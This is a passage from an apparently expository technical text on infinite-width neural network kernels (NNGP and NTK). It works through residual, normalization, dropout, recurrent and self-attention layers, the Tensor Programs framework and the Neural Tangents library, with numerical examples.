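ρ_new = (ρ + α²T(ρ))/(1 + α²).

Each block therefore moves ρ only α²/(1 + α²) as far as a plain layer would. Practical networks use α = 1, which makes this fraction one half. The table compares the normalized kernels of p and q in a plain dense network and in a residual network whose blocks each consist of a ReLU and a dense layer.

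| Hidden layers | K, plain | K, with skips | Θ, plain | Θ, with skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.554 | 0.471 | 0.481 |
| 2 | 0.684 | 0.600 | 0.450 | 0.466 |
| 3 | 0.738 | 0.639 | 0.434 | 0.453 |
| 10 | 0.898 | 0.799 | 0.373 | 0.400 |

Skip connections therefore slow the loss of information with depth but do not prevent it. The angle between two inputs shrinks like 6π/l, compared with 3π/l in the plain network, and the normalized kernels tend to the same limits, 1 for K and 1/4 for Θ.

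At finite depth, the slower collapse makes the equations easier to solve. Gradient descent needs more steps when a matrix has a large condition number, which is the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. After ten layers, the matrix of K on p and q has a condition number of about 19 without skips and 9 with them. Barzilai and colleagues prove a similar advantage for K, which governs the training of the last layer. The example shows no gain for Θ, whose condition number is 2.2 without skips and 2.3 with them.

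Earlier analyses of dense residual networks set the weight to α = L^(−γ), where L is the number of blocks. The total movement of ρ is then roughly that of Lα² plain layers. For γ = 1/2, this is one layer at any depth, and the normalized K(p, q) tends to about 0.59 as L grows. For larger γ, the total movement of ρ tends to zero.

Some of these analyses found that Θ keeps a useful limit at infinite depth, but Barzilai and colleagues point out that this depends on leaving the last layer untrained. For γ above 1/2, the blocks contribute about Lα² times the tangent kernel of a network with one hidden layer. Rescaling this term gives a useful kernel if only the blocks train. Training the last layer too adds K, which stays of order one while Lα² goes to zero, so Θ becomes the plain inner product and the network can learn only linear functions.

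Bounded nonlinearities also avoid the doubling of K(x, x). *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks through Partial Jacobians* (2021) shows that K grows linearly with depth for erf units and full-strength skips, since T cannot exceed 1. The gradients still grow faster than any power of the depth, because Ṫ(x, x) for erf falls like 1/√l at layer l, and a product of factors 1 + c/√l over L layers grows roughly like e^(2c√L).

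Skip connections hardly change the kind of function that the kernels can fit. For dense ReLU networks, *Spectral Analysis of the Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Residual Networks* (2021) proves that Θ has the same function space with and without skips. This is also the space of the Laplace kernel exp(−c|x − x′|) on the sphere. For convolutional networks, Barzilai and colleagues find that the eigenvalues decay at similar rates with and without skips, but that residual kernels put more weight on nearby pixels. They explain that a signal can skip any of the blocks, so a residual network resembles a weighted ensemble of networks of different depths, and the shallow ones have small windows.

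On the ring of four pixels, a convolution alone shrinks the slowest-decaying pattern of differences between same-pixel entries to 1/3 of its previous size, relative to the average. A block that adds the convolution to its input, without a nonlinearity, shrinks it only to (1 + 1/3)/2 = 2/3.

Skip connections may also bring finite networks closer to the infinite limit. *On Random Kernels of Residual Architectures* (2020) calculates corrections for finite width and depth and concludes that residual networks are much closer to the kernel regime than plain ones, even when they are deep.

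### Layer normalization

Layer normalization takes all the units of a layer for one input, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. In a wide layer the pre-activations z_i(x) are independent Gaussians with mean zero, so the mean over the units tends to zero and the variance to K(x, x). The operation becomes division by the constant √K(x, x), which gives the rule

K → K/√(K(x, x)K(x′, x′)),  Θ → Θ/√(K(x, x)K(x′, x′)).

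The standard deviation also depends on the weights, so it has a gradient too. Because it is an average over n units whose gradients are nearly orthogonal, the squared length of its gradient is of order 1/n, and its contribution to Θ vanishes in the infinite-width limit.

After the residual block in the example, layer normalization turns K(p, q) = 1.184 into 0.592 and Θ(p, q) = 1.851 into 0.926. Neural Tangents' *Source code for neural_tangents._src.stax.linear* applies this rule only to Gaussian inputs and requires the normalization to include the channels, because averages over pixels alone have a fixed number of terms and would stay random in the infinite-width limit.

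*Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks through Partial Jacobians* also reports that layer normalization combined with full-strength skips makes a network trainable at any weight variance. To see how, suppose that each main branch consists of a normalization, a ReLU and a dense layer. Every branch adds exactly 1 to K(x, x), so K(x, x) is l + 1 after l blocks instead of 2^l. Over L blocks, the squared length of the gradient grows by a factor of L + 1 instead of 2^L.

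The normalized K also changes more slowly with depth, because block l + 1 has a relative weight of only 1/(l + 2). One hundred blocks change it about as much as four plain layers do.

### Dropout

During training, dropout sets each activation to zero at random and divides the remaining ones by the probability r of keeping an activation. Each input gets its own random choices. For two different inputs, the average product of activations does not change. For an input paired with itself, the square of an activation survives with probability r and has been divided by r², so its average grows by 1/r. The gradients gain the same factors:

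| Operation | Different inputs | An input with itself |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout, K | K(x, x′) | K(x, x)/r |
| Dropout, Θ | Θ(x, x′) | Θ(x, x)/r |

In a convolutional network, the factor 1/r applies only where the pixels are also the same.

With r = 0.8 after a single hidden ReLU layer, K(p, p) rises from 1 to 1.25 and K(p, q) stays at 0.609. If f(p) = 2 is the only observation, regression with K now predicts 0.97 at q instead of 1.22. Assuming noise of variance 0.25 in the target gives the same prediction. Dropout just before the readout therefore acts like assuming noisy targets, provided that all training inputs have the same K(x, x). This holds when the random choices are drawn once and kept fixed, whereas ordinary training redraws them at every step.

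The library leaves the kernels unchanged in test mode, when dropout is inactive. It also treats the output of dropout as non-Gaussian, so a layer with weights must come before the next nonlinearity.

### Why batch normalization needs the whole batch

The original wide residual networks use batch normalization, which the infinite version leaves out. Batch normalization normalizes each unit using its mean and standard deviation over a batch of inputs. The output for x depends on every other input in the batch, so K(x, x), K(x, x′) and K(x′, x′) no longer determine the new K(x, x′).

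If the batch contains only p and q, subtracting the mean of each unit's two values and dividing by their standard deviation always gives 1 and −1, so the normalized K(p, q) is −1 whatever the angle between the inputs. Adding a third input at 60 degrees to both changes K(p, q) to −1/2, because each unit's three normalized values must sum to zero and, by symmetry, all pairs have the same covariance.

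For a batch of B inputs, the new kernel matrix is an average over B jointly Gaussian variables, whereas T averages over only two. Any change to the batch therefore changes the whole matrix. A general theorem from 2019 proves that random networks with batch normalization still converge to Gaussian processes in the infinite-width limit.

Batch normalization also changes the behaviour at large depth. *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* cites work showing that batch normalization helps to remove the ordered phase, in which inputs become perfectly correlated. This is plausible because the normalized values in a batch sum to zero, so the values of distinct inputs have an average covariance of −1/(B − 1).

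### Three functions for each layer

Working out an infinite network by hand could take months, according to Schoenholz and Novak (2020), in *Fast and Easy Infinitely Wide Networks with Neural Tangents*. The library instead gives every layer three functions:

- `init_fn` draws random weights for a finite layer;
- `apply_fn` computes the layer's output from its weights and input;
- `kernel_fn` takes the kernels before the layer and returns the kernels after it.

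`serial` combines layers by applying them one after another, and `parallel` combines them by applying them side by side, as a residual block requires. Both operations also combine the layers' `init_fn`, `apply_fn` and `kernel_fn`, so a complete network has all three functions too. About twenty lines of code define both the finite and the infinite WRN-28 in this way. The number of channels affects only the finite network.

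The `kernel_fn` functions pass along an object that holds K, Θ, the variances K(x, x) and K(x′, x′), and a flag for whether the values are Gaussian. Google's code sets this flag to false for the network's inputs. A dense or convolutional layer changes it to true, and a nonlinearity changes it back to false.

If the note is false when Google's code reaches a nonlinearity, the code stops with the error "the input to the activation function must be Gaussian". This happens when a network applies a ReLU directly to its inputs, or two ReLUs in a row. Without this check, the result would be wrong. For example, the scaled ReLU satisfies φ(φ(z)) = √2·φ(z), so two in a row give K(p, p) = 2 and K(p, q) = 1.218, whereas applying T twice would give 1 and 0.684. In WRN-28, the ReLU at the start of each block follows a convolution or a sum of Gaussian branches, so the ReLU inputs are Gaussian throughout.

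The library also works out which pixel pairs it must track. For a network of 21 convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 images, Novak and colleagues found that computing each entry of Θ took 2.7 milliseconds with global average pooling and 0.0047 milliseconds with flattening, on the same graphics processor.

### Sampling kernels without closed forms

For architectures with no `kernel_fn`, the library can average the empirical K and Θ of many random finite networks. This method needs only `init_fn` and `apply_fn`, so it works with networks from any software library. Novak and colleagues illustrate it by averaging over 128 random networks, each with a dense layer of 64 units, batch normalization, a sigmoid and a dense output. With batch normalization, the estimate is valid only for the batch it was computed on.

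To test the method, they estimated the kernels of WRN-28, whose exact kernels are known. They compared 100 CIFAR-10 images with 50 others, all shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels, and varied the widening factor k and the number of random networks. They measured error as the sum of the squared differences between the sampled and exact matrices, divided by the sum of the squared exact entries. For both K and Θ, the error fell as the networks became wider and as more of them were averaged.

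Averaging over networks of fixed width n cannot remove all of the error. In a deep network the covariance entering each layer is random, and averaging T over these covariances gives a different result from applying T to their average. The resulting bias is of order 1/n, so its square is of order 1/n², while the variance of an average over M networks is of order 1/(Mn). The bias therefore matters only when M is comparable to n or larger, and in the experiment it was small relative to the variance.

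A kernel with a small relative error can still give poor predictions, as the sampled pooled kernels did on aeroplanes and cars. Even the exact kernels of the infinite WRN-28 are badly conditioned, and Novak and colleagues suspect that this caused numerical problems when they computed the likelihood of the test data. The infinite WRN-28 still classified CIFAR-10 images more accurately than their dense and flattened convolutional kernels.

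According to the rules of thumb in the library's guide, dense networks of width 512 usually agree very well with their linear approximation during training, and convolutional networks with 512 channels agree reasonably well. The guide advises starting with a wide network, a small dataset and a small learning rate.

### The library today

Novak and colleagues' library is no longer being developed. An index of public software, last updated for this project in May 2025, lists its repository as archived, and therefore read-only, with the last change on 1 March 2024. By then more than 100 papers had used the library.

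The reference documentation for Neural Tangents' *nt.stax* was still online in July 2026. It lists many more nonlinearities than the original paper, including the GELU, as well as dropout, layer normalization and self-attention, but still no batch normalization. The archived code is still available for computing exact infinite-width kernels. Empirical kernels do not require this code, because any software that differentiates a network's outputs with respect to its weights can compute them.

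## A recurrent network and the general theorem for reused weights

Every network so far draws new weights for each layer. A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and applies the same weights at every step. Let x = (x_1, …, x_T) be a sequence of vectors. The network has a state s_t of n units, which starts at s_0 = 0, and computes

z_t = W s_(t−1) + U x_t,  s_t = φ(z_t),  f(x) = (1/√n) Σ_j v_j s_(T,j).

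The entries of W are independent Gaussians with variance 1/n, and those of U and v have variance 1. Unrolled over time, the recurrent network is a dense network with T hidden layers, except that layer t also receives the input x_t and all layers share W and U.

### Why the layer-by-layer argument fails

The proof for dense networks fixes the activations of one layer and relies on the next layer's weights still being independent Gaussian draws. In a recurrent network, this independence fails at the third step. The state s_2 = φ(W s_1 + U x_2) already depends on W, so fixing the first two steps also fixes the product W s_1, and W is no longer a matrix of independent Gaussians. *Tensor Programs I* (Yang, 2019) identifies this as where the older proofs fail. *Tensor Programs IIb* (Yang and Littwin, 2021) points out that sending the widths to infinity one layer after another makes no sense here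 either, because all the steps share one width.

Conditioning on what is already known about W repairs the argument. Split s_2 into a part along s_1 and a remainder r at a right angle to it:

s_2 = αs_1 + r,  W s_2 = αW s_1 + W r,  α = s_1·s_2/|s_1|².

The first two steps determine W s_1 but give no information about how W acts on vectors orthogonal to s_1, such as r. W r is therefore fresh Gaussian noise with variance |r|²/n in each coordinate. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs* (Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan, 2026) works through the same decomposition for a matrix with two earlier uses.

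For the sequence (p, q), the two points 60 degrees apart from the earlier examples, α tends to 0.729. The third step's recurrent input, W s_2, is therefore 0.729 times the second step's, W s_1, plus new noise of variance 1.47. The coordinates of W s_1 and W s_2 have covariance s_1·s_2/n, the same as for a fresh matrix applied to two fixed vectors. The only effect of reusing W is that W s_1 and W s_2 are correlated, so the kernel must include covariances between different steps.

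### Networks as programs

Yang did not repeat this repair for each architecture. Tensor Programs, the framework of that paper and its sequels, describes a network's computation as a list of vectors of length n. The list starts with some random Gaussian vectors and matrices, and each new line comes from earlier lines in one of three ways:

- multiply a vector by one of the random matrices;
- add vectors with fixed coefficients;
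- apply a function to each coordinate of one or several vectors.

For the recurrent network, the program's lines are h_t = W s_(t−1), z_t = h_t + U x_t and s_t = φ(z_t), in that order. The program starts from the Gaussian vectors U x_t because the inputs x_t have a fixed dimension. A program can contain the lines for several input sequences and use the same matrix as often as necessary.

When n is large, the n coordinates of any vector g in the program behave like independent draws of one random variable Z^g. The variables of different vectors may be correlated. Two rules determine them:

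1. If g = ψ(a, b) coordinate by coordinate, then Z^g = ψ(Z^a, Z^b).
2. For a matrix W whose entries have variance σ_W²/n, the variables Z^(Wa) and Z^(Wb) are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and covariance σ_W² E[Z^a Z^b]. Products with different matrices are independent.

The second rule holds even if b depends on Wa, as the decomposition of s_2 suggests. Yang's master theorem makes the picture exact. For the Gaussian vectors g, h, … of a program and a function ψ,

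(1/n) Σ_i ψ(g_i, h_i, …) → E[ψ(Z^g, Z^h, …)]

almost surely as n grows. The functions need not be smooth. It is enough that they grow more slowly than the exponential of a square, or more precisely that a bound exp(C|z|^(2−ε) + c) holds for some positive constants. Choosing ψ as the product of two activations gives the NNGP kernel. If the readout weights v appear nowhere else in the network, the outputs become a Gaussian process for the same reason as in a dense network.

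### Two time steps

Let K_tt′(x, x′) be the covariance between one unit's value z_t on the sequence x and its value z_t′ on x′. The two rules give

K_tt′(x, x′) = x_t·x′_t′ + T(K_(t−1,t′−1)(x, x′)),

where the second term is absent if t or t′ is 1. T takes its variances from the entries K_(t−1,t−1)(x, x) and K_(t′−1,t′−1)(x′, x′).

The sequences x = (p, q) and x′ = (q, p) contain the same two points in opposite orders. The variances are 1 at the first step and 2 at the second. The covariances between the two sequences are as follows.

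| | x′, step 1 (input q) | x′, step 2 (input p) |
|---|---|---|
| x, step 1 (input p) | 0.5 | 1 |
| x, step 2 (input q) | 1 | 1.109 |

The last entry is p·q + T(0.5) = 0.5 + 0.609 = 1.109. The readout follows the second step, so the output kernel is K(x, x′) = T(1.109) = 1.292, with both variances equal to 2. A sequence paired with itself has K = 2, so the normalized similarity is 1.292/2 = 0.646.

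### Gradients through time

Let b_t be √n times the gradient of the output with respect to z_t. Backpropagation computes these vectors from the last step to the first:

b_T = φ′(z_T) · v,  b_(t−1) = φ′(z_(t−1)) · Wᵀb_t,

with products taken coordinate by coordinate. As with a shared filter, a reused weight contributes one term to the tangent kernel for each pair of its uses, here for each pair of steps. Yang (2020), in *Tensor Programs II*, writes the tangent kernel of any network as such a sum. For the recurrent network the contributions of W and U combine into

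Θ(x, x′) = K(x, x′) + Σ_t Σ_t′ D_tt′ K_tt′(x, x′),

where D_tt′ is the limit of b_t(x)·b_t′(x′)/n and the first term comes from the readout weights.

Suppose for the moment that the transposed matrix Wᵀ in the backward pass were a fresh random matrix, independent of the W in the forward pass. The second rule would then give

D_tt′ = Ṫ(K_tt′) · D_(t+1,t′+1),

starting from Ṫ(K_TT′) at the last steps of the two sequences. If t and t′ are different numbers of steps from the end, the recursion reaches a pair in which one vector contains v directly and the other contains Wᵀ times something. Their covariance is zero, so D_tt′ is zero too.

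In the example D_22 = Ṫ(1.109) = 0.687, again with variances of 2, and D_11 = 0.667 · 0.687 = 0.458. Therefore

Θ(x, x′) = 1.292 + 0.687 · 1.109 + 0.458 · 0.5 = 2.283,

and a sequence paired with itself has Θ = 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. The normalized similarity is 0.457. If f(x) = 2 is the only observation, regression with K predicts 1.29 at x′ and regression with Θ predicts 0.91. As in dense networks, one forward pass gives the same result, with Θ_tt′ = K_tt′ + Ṫ(K_(t−1,t′−1))Θ_(t−1,t′−1).

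### When the transposed weights count as fresh

The gradient independence assumption treats Wᵀ in the backward pass as independent of W in the forward pass. In dense networks, its justification relied on the forward pass using each matrix only once per input. Yang's 2020 paper shows that for general networks, the assumption's validity depends on the output weights rather than the hidden matrices. The assumption gives the exact tangent kernel at initialization if the output weights have mean zero, are independent of all other parameters and appear nowhere else in the network. Even then, repeated uses of Wᵀ in the backward pass must be treated as uses of a single matrix.

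Yang also gives a small network in which the shortcut fails because the readout is a plain average. Let a be the vector of n ones and compute

h = W a,  y = (1/n) Σ_i h_i².

The gradient of y with respect to a, multiplied by n, is 2Wᵀh = 2WᵀW a. If Wᵀ were a fresh matrix, the coordinates of this vector would be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4. But coordinate i of WᵀW a is

Σ_j W_ji² + Σ_j Σ_(k≠i) W_ji W_jk.

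The first sum tends to 1 because it adds n squares with mean 1/n. The second tends to a standard Gaussian. The gradient therefore has mean 2 and variance 4, so its mean square is 8. The shortcut gives 4, which would halve the contribution to Θ of any weights that feed into a.

With a random readout y = (1/√n) Σ_j v_j h_j², the first sum becomes Σ_j v_j W_ji², which tends to zero because its terms have random signs, so the shortcut gives the right answer. In general, W and its transpose can interact only along a path through the output weights, which introduces an unpaired factor v_j that averages to zero. Yang gave a second proof in *Tensor Programs III* (2020), which averages over v first and turns the inner product of two gradients into the trace of a matrix product.

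The condition is easy to check, and most standard architectures meet it. A network that reuses its input weights as output weights does not. However, the condition is only sufficient, and Yang states a more general one.

### What sharing over time changes

The output kernel of two sequences of equal length depends only on the diagonal of the table, so the two entries of 1, where x and x′ read the same point at different steps, have no effect on K(x, x′) or Θ(x, x′). A network with separate matrices for every step would have zeros there but the same kernels. Alemohammad, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *The Recurrent Neural Tangent Kernel*, prove this for any number of recurrent layers. The flattened convolutional network likewise had the same kernels with and without shared filters. Averaging the states over all steps before the readout would make the kernel depend on the whole table, as global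 average pooling does.

Sharing does matter when the sequences have different lengths. For x = (p, q) and the one-step sequence (q), the recursion aligns the sequences at their ends, where both read q, and gives K = 1.068 and Θ = 1.818. After normalization these are 0.755 and 0.575, both higher than for the pair (p, q) and (q, p). If each step had its own weights, numbered from the start, the final steps of the two sequences would use different matrices and the normalized K would drop to 0.318, the value for unrelated inputs.

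Alemohammad and colleagues tested the recurrent tangent kernel on 56 collections of time series, each with fewer than 1,000 training examples and fewer than 1,000 steps. They used each kernel in a support vector machine to classify the series. The table gives the mean test accuracy in percent.

| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Recurrent tangent kernel | 80.15 |
| Gaussian kernel | 78.15 |
| Dense tangent kernel | 77.74 |
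| Polynomial kernel | 77.69 |
| Trained gated recurrent network (GRU) | 69.50 |
| Trained simple recurrent network, identity start | 63.08 |
| Trained simple recurrent network, Gaussian start | 55.98 |

The recurrent kernel's lead of two points over a Gaussian kernel is modest. All series within a collection had the same length, so the comparison did not test the kernel's ability to compare series of different lengths. The trained networks probably did poorly because the data sets were small. A separate test used 20 training windows of varying length from a noisy sine wave. The other kernels needed the windows padded with zeros, and the recurrent kernel's advantage grew as the lengths varied more. On Google's share price, repeating the previous day's value beat every kernel.

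The variance of W affects how much each time step contributes to the kernel. Each step further from the end multiplies the backward factor by another σ_w²Ṫ. For ReLU units, Alemohammad and colleagues found that the kernel responds about equally to all steps at the critical variance, which is 1 in the convention used for the worked examples. A slightly smaller variance makes the kernel depend mainly on the last steps, and a slightly larger one makes it depend mainly on the first steps.

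### Networks that the theorem covers

Many layers can be written using the three kinds of program line. A convolutional network has one vector of length n for each pixel, and each filter offset r has its own matrix W_r, which the program reuses at every pixel. The covariance rule then gives the averaging operation A. Skip connections are sums of vectors. Long short-term memory networks and GRUs are recurrent networks with gates that control how much of the old state to keep by multiplying vectors coordinate by coordinate. Batch normalization also acts coordinate by coordinate, but on the vectors of all the inputs in a batch at once.

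Layer normalization and attention need one more instruction, which averages the coordinates of a vector. The average converges to a constant, so in the limit it is a fixed parameter of the function applied next. This covers attention if the attention scores are averages over the width. With a larger scaling, the scores remain random in the limit.

Yang used these instructions to prove the Gaussian process limit for compositions of all these layers in 2019, and the convergence of the tangent kernel at initialization in 2020. In these theorems, the numbers of layers and time steps stay fixed as the width grows.

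Simulations agree with the calculated kernels. Yang passed two versions of a sentence about a fox jumping over a dog, seven and nine words long, through random recurrent networks with 1,000 erf units. Each network produced an output after every word. Across 100,000 networks, the joint distribution of the two final outputs matched the predicted Gaussian. In a simple recurrent network, a GRU, a transformer and a dense network with batch normalization, the relative error of the empirical NNGP kernel fell like 1/√n as the width n grew from 32 to 8,192. The kernel also depends on context. The words "lazy" and "dog" have dissimilar input vectors, but the outputs after them are strongly correlated because the sentences up to that point are nearly the same.

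### Training follows the same kernel

Convergence at initialization says nothing about whether the kernel stays fixed during training. Yang and Littwin proved that it does for every network that a program can express, if the nonlinearities have derivatives that grow at most polynomially. They use the NTK parameterization and train on one example at a time. If x_k is the example at step k and ℓ′ the derivative of its loss, then in the infinite-width limit the output at any input x changes by

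f_(k+1)(x) − f_k(x) = −Θ(x, x_k) ℓ′(f_k(x_k)).

Here Θ is the kernel at initialization, and the learning rate is 1. The result extends to larger batches, other learning rates and layers whose widths grow in fixed proportions. A program can also describe training with weight decay, but then the kernel generally changes from step to step.

Earlier proofs bounded how far the kernel can drift, with a new argument for each architecture. Yang and Littwin instead write all of training as one program. Each coordinate of an activation vector changes by order 1/√n in a training step, so the program contains these changes multiplied by √n. The master theorem then gives the distribution of the scaled changes.

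The gradient independence assumption cannot be used in this program. Take a dense network with two hidden layers, where W connects the first to the second. A gradient step on the first-layer weights changes the first layer's activations in a direction that contains Wᵀb, where b is the gradient vector at the second layer. The next forward pass multiplies this change by W. As in the counterexample,

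WWᵀb = b + Gaussian noise,

and the part along b is what moves the output. Had Wᵀ been a fresh matrix, only the noise would remain, and training the first layer would have no effect on the output. For a vector y that is a coordinatewise function of Wᵀb, the general rule is

Z^(Wy) = G + Z^b · E[∂Z^y/∂Z^(Wᵀb)],

with G Gaussian. The extra term reproduces exactly the first layer's contribution to Θ.

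For architectures with reused weights, the proof follows each path a gradient can take back through the program. A pair of paths contributes to the kernel only if both pass through the same matrices in the same order. In the recurrent network, a path from step t to the end passes through W once per step, so only steps at equal distances from the end can match, which agrees with the recursion for D.

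The theorem holds for a fixed number of training steps as the width goes to infinity, so it does not cover training until convergence. For recurrent networks trained with squared loss, Alemohammad and colleagues prove that the kernel changes by at most order 1/√n over unlimited training time if the smallest eigenvalue of Θ(X, X) is positive.

### How fast finite programs approach the limit

Yang's theorems also give no rate of convergence. Agazzi and colleagues supplied one in July 2026 for the forward pass. They compare a program run with real random matrices of finite width to the same program with every matrix product replaced by its Gaussian limit. Their measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest typical distance between paired draws from two distributions, over all ways of pairing them. For all the vectors of the program together, each divided by the square root of its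 length, the distance is at most

c · Σ_m 1/√m,

where m runs over the hidden widths and c does not depend on them. Halving the bound therefore takes four times the width. Empirical NNGP kernels obey a bound of the same order. For the recurrent network with two time steps, the bound is c/√n.

The proof constructs the finite-width and infinite-width runs of the program together and uses the same Gaussian noise for both at each matrix product. Given the earlier lines, each product is Gaussian, with a mean and variance that depend only on inner products of vectors to which the program has already applied the matrix. These inner products are averages over n coordinates, and their error of order 1/√n carries over to the next line.

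The theorem requires nonlinearities that are Lipschitz, which means their slope is bounded. ReLU, tanh and erf qualify, but the squaring function in Yang's counterexample does not. The theorem covers only the forward pass, so it bounds the error in K but not the error in Θ. The constant c depends on the length of the program, the inputs and the nonlinearities. Agazzi and colleagues do not compute it, so the bound does not give the width a particular network needs.

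The result extends to layer normalization and to attention with averaged scores if, in the infinite-width limit, no pre-activation vector is an exact linear combination of the others. Without normalization or attention, the proof can remove the program lines that compute such redundant vectors, because the same linear relation also holds at finite width. When the program includes random averages, a relation that is exact in the limit may hold only approximately at finite width.

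For dense networks, the distance between the outputs and their Gaussian limit is known to shrink faster, like 1/n. This agrees with the fourth moment 3 + 15/n of a network with one hidden layer. Agazzi and colleagues measured the rate for four architectures by comparing the outputs of 5,000 random networks at each width with the limiting distribution. The rate is the exponent a when the distance is proportional to n^(−a).

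| Architecture | Measured exponent a |
|---|---|
| Dense, one hidden layer | 0.721 |
| Dense, four layers | 0.916 |
| Residual | 0.797 |
| Recurrent, five time steps | 0.579 |

The number of sampled networks is the same at every width, so sampling noise adds a roughly constant amount to each distance and hides part of the decline. Agazzi and colleagues estimate that this noise dominates above a width of about 70. The true exponents are therefore probably larger than the measured ones. The recurrent network's measured exponent of 0.579 is compatible with the proved rate of 1/√n, but does not rule out the faster rate of dense networks.

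## A self-attention layer

The Tensor Programs theorem covers attention only if the attention scores are averages over the width. Transformers usually divide the sum by the square root of the width instead of the width. The scores then stay random however wide the layer is, and the output need not be Gaussian. The limit depends on the scaling of the scores and the number of attention heads.

### Queries, keys and values

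A self-attention layer takes in d tokens, such as the words of a sentence or the pixels of an image, and produces a new vector for each position. Let g_s be the vector of n activations at position s. Three random weight matrices turn it into a query, a key and a value:

q_s = W_Q g_s,  k_s = W_K g_s,  v_s = W_V g_s.

The score G_sr compares the query at position s with the key at position r. The softmax function then turns the scores of each position into positive weights that sum to one:

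G_sr = (1/√n) q_s·k_r,  P_sr = exp(G_sr)/Σ_t exp(G_st).

The output at position s is Σ_r P_sr v_r, a weighted average of the values. A layer with H heads runs H copies of this computation in parallel, each with its own weights, and combines their outputs with one more random matrix.

The output multiplies two random quantities, the attention weights P and the values v. A head has d² scores at any width, so no average over many terms removes their randomness, and all units of the head's output share the same P. Let K_ss′(x, x′) be the incoming kernel, with one entry for each pair of positions as in a convolutional network. Given P, one head's output is Gaussian in a wide layer, with covariance

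Σ_r Σ_r′ P_sr(x) K_rr′(x, x′) P_s′r′(x′).

If P stays random as the width grows, the output is a mixture of Gaussians with different covariances. Two output units are then uncorrelated but not independent, so the argument used for every earlier layer fails.

### Finitely many heads

Each score is a sum of n products with mean zero, divided by √n. It therefore tends to a Gaussian, and the covariance of two scores in the same head is

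E[G_sr(x) G_s′r′(x′)] = K_ss′(x, x′) K_rr′(x, x′).

The first factor comes from the queries and the second from the keys. Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025), in *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer*, proved that the scores also become independent of the values, although the same activations produce both. A single unit contributes only a term of order 1/√n to a score, so its activation is almost independent of the score. For any fixed number of heads, the output is therefore Gaussian given the scores, but not Gaussian overall.

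How far the output departs from a Gaussian depends on the tokens. Take one head and the sequence x = (p, q), where p and q are again 60 degrees apart, and let the incoming K be the table of inner products. Position 1 puts weight a on p and 1 − a on q, where a = 1/(1 + e^(−D)) and D = G_11 − G_12 is a standard Gaussian. Given a, the output has variance 1 − a(1 − a), which lies between 0.75 and 1. Averaged over a, the output's fourth moment is 3.01 times its squared variance, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. The departure can be larger with d orthogonal unit-length tokens, because the variance given the attention weights can then range from 1/d to 1.

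Sakai and colleagues simulated a layer with four unrelated tokens and two heads at widths 16, 64, 256 and 1,024. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the simulated and predicted distributions, measured over ten trials, fell steadily as the width increased. At width 256, the prediction matched the histograms for both 1 head and 256 heads. It also held when they fixed the size of each head at 64, as practical transformers do, and increased the width and the number of heads together, up to width 1,024 with 16 heads.

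### Infinitely many heads

Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Infinite attention*, recovered a Gaussian process by letting the number of heads H grow as well. Given the activations that enter the layer, the heads are independent and identically distributed, so the central limit theorem applies to the sum over heads instead of the sum over units. In a deep network the incoming activations are random at finite width, so the heads are only exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. The proof uses a central limit theorem for exchangeable sequences, which requires that the contributions of different heads are uncorrelated, that their squares become uncorrelated in the limit, and that their third moments grow more slowly than √H.

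As the width, the size of the queries and keys, and the number of heads all go to infinity, the output becomes a Gaussian process with kernel

K_new,ss′(x, x′) = Σ_r Σ_r′ K_rr′(x, x′) E[P_sr(x) P_s′r′(x′)].

In simulations at width 1,000, the output of one head clearly deviated from a Gaussian, while the output of 100 heads did not.

Other kinds of attention change only the distribution of P. *Gaussian Process Limit Reveals Structural Benefits of Graph Transformers* (Ayday, Yang and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) derives such kernels for networks that attend to the nodes of a graph. Graph attention networks compute each score by adding a term from each of the two nodes, so the score covariance contains the sum K_ss′ + K_rr′ instead of the product. The graph networks also needed both many units and many heads before their outputs looked Gaussian. In graphs with clear communities, plain graph convolutions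 make all nodes alike as depth grows, whereas the attention kernels can keep the communities apart under certain conditions.

### Scores that become constant

In 2019 Greg Yang avoided the random scores by dividing them by n instead of √n. Each score is then an average that converges to a constant, so a single head is enough for a Gaussian process. But if W_Q and W_K are independent, this constant is zero, so every position attends equally to all d positions and the layer acts as average pooling.

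Hron and colleagues avoid this by setting W_Q = W_K at initialization. The score G_sr then tends to K_sr(x, x), so a position attends most to the tokens that resemble its own. With P(x) = softmax(K(x, x)), applied to each row, the rule is a product of d × d tables:

K_new(x, x′) = P(x) K(x, x′) P(x′)ᵀ.

Constant attention weights make the layer less expressive. A convolution averages the entries K_(s+r, s′+r), where both positions shift by the same offset r. Constant weights cannot compute this average for every kernel, because the product P_sr P_s′r′ pairs each position r with every position r′. Random weights can compute it if each head attends to a single random offset and uses the same offset for both inputs. The average over heads is then exactly the convolution operation A. Hron and colleagues prove that the 1/√n scaling allows such a distribution of weights and the 1/n scaling does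 not.

### The tangent kernel

The tangent kernel adds a term for each way in which a weight can affect the output. With constant scores, only two of the layer's own weight matrices matter, those for the values and for the output. Each contributes K_new, because the output is linear in each of them. Earlier weights act through the values, so

Θ_new(x, x′) = 2K_new(x, x′) + P(x) Θ(x, x′) P(x′)ᵀ.

With the 1/√n scaling, the queries and keys also contribute, and the rule includes averages of the softmax's derivatives. Like E[P_sr P_s′r′], these averages have no closed formula, so one has to estimate them by sampling the scores.

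Hron and colleagues therefore also study attention that uses the raw scores as weights, without the softmax. Since E[G_sr(x)G_s′r′(x′)] is a product of two kernel entries, the rules become simple:

K_new,ss′ = K_ss′ Σ_r Σ_r′ K_rr′²,

Θ_new,ss′ = 4K_new,ss′ + Θ_ss′ Σ_r Σ_r′ K_rr′² + 2K_ss′ Σ_r Σ_r′ K_rr′Θ_rr′,

where every entry on the right refers to the pair (x, x′). The output is now linear in all four weight matrices, which gives the factor 4. The other two terms follow the product rule. Earlier weights act through the query at position s, which replaces K_ss′ by Θ_ss′, or through the keys and values at the other positions, each of which replaces one factor K_rr′ by Θ_rr′.

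Raw scores are much further from Gaussian at a finite number of heads. For x = (p, q) and H heads, the fourth moment at position 1 is (3 + 4.92/H) times the squared variance. This factor is 7.92 for one head and 3.05 for a hundred.

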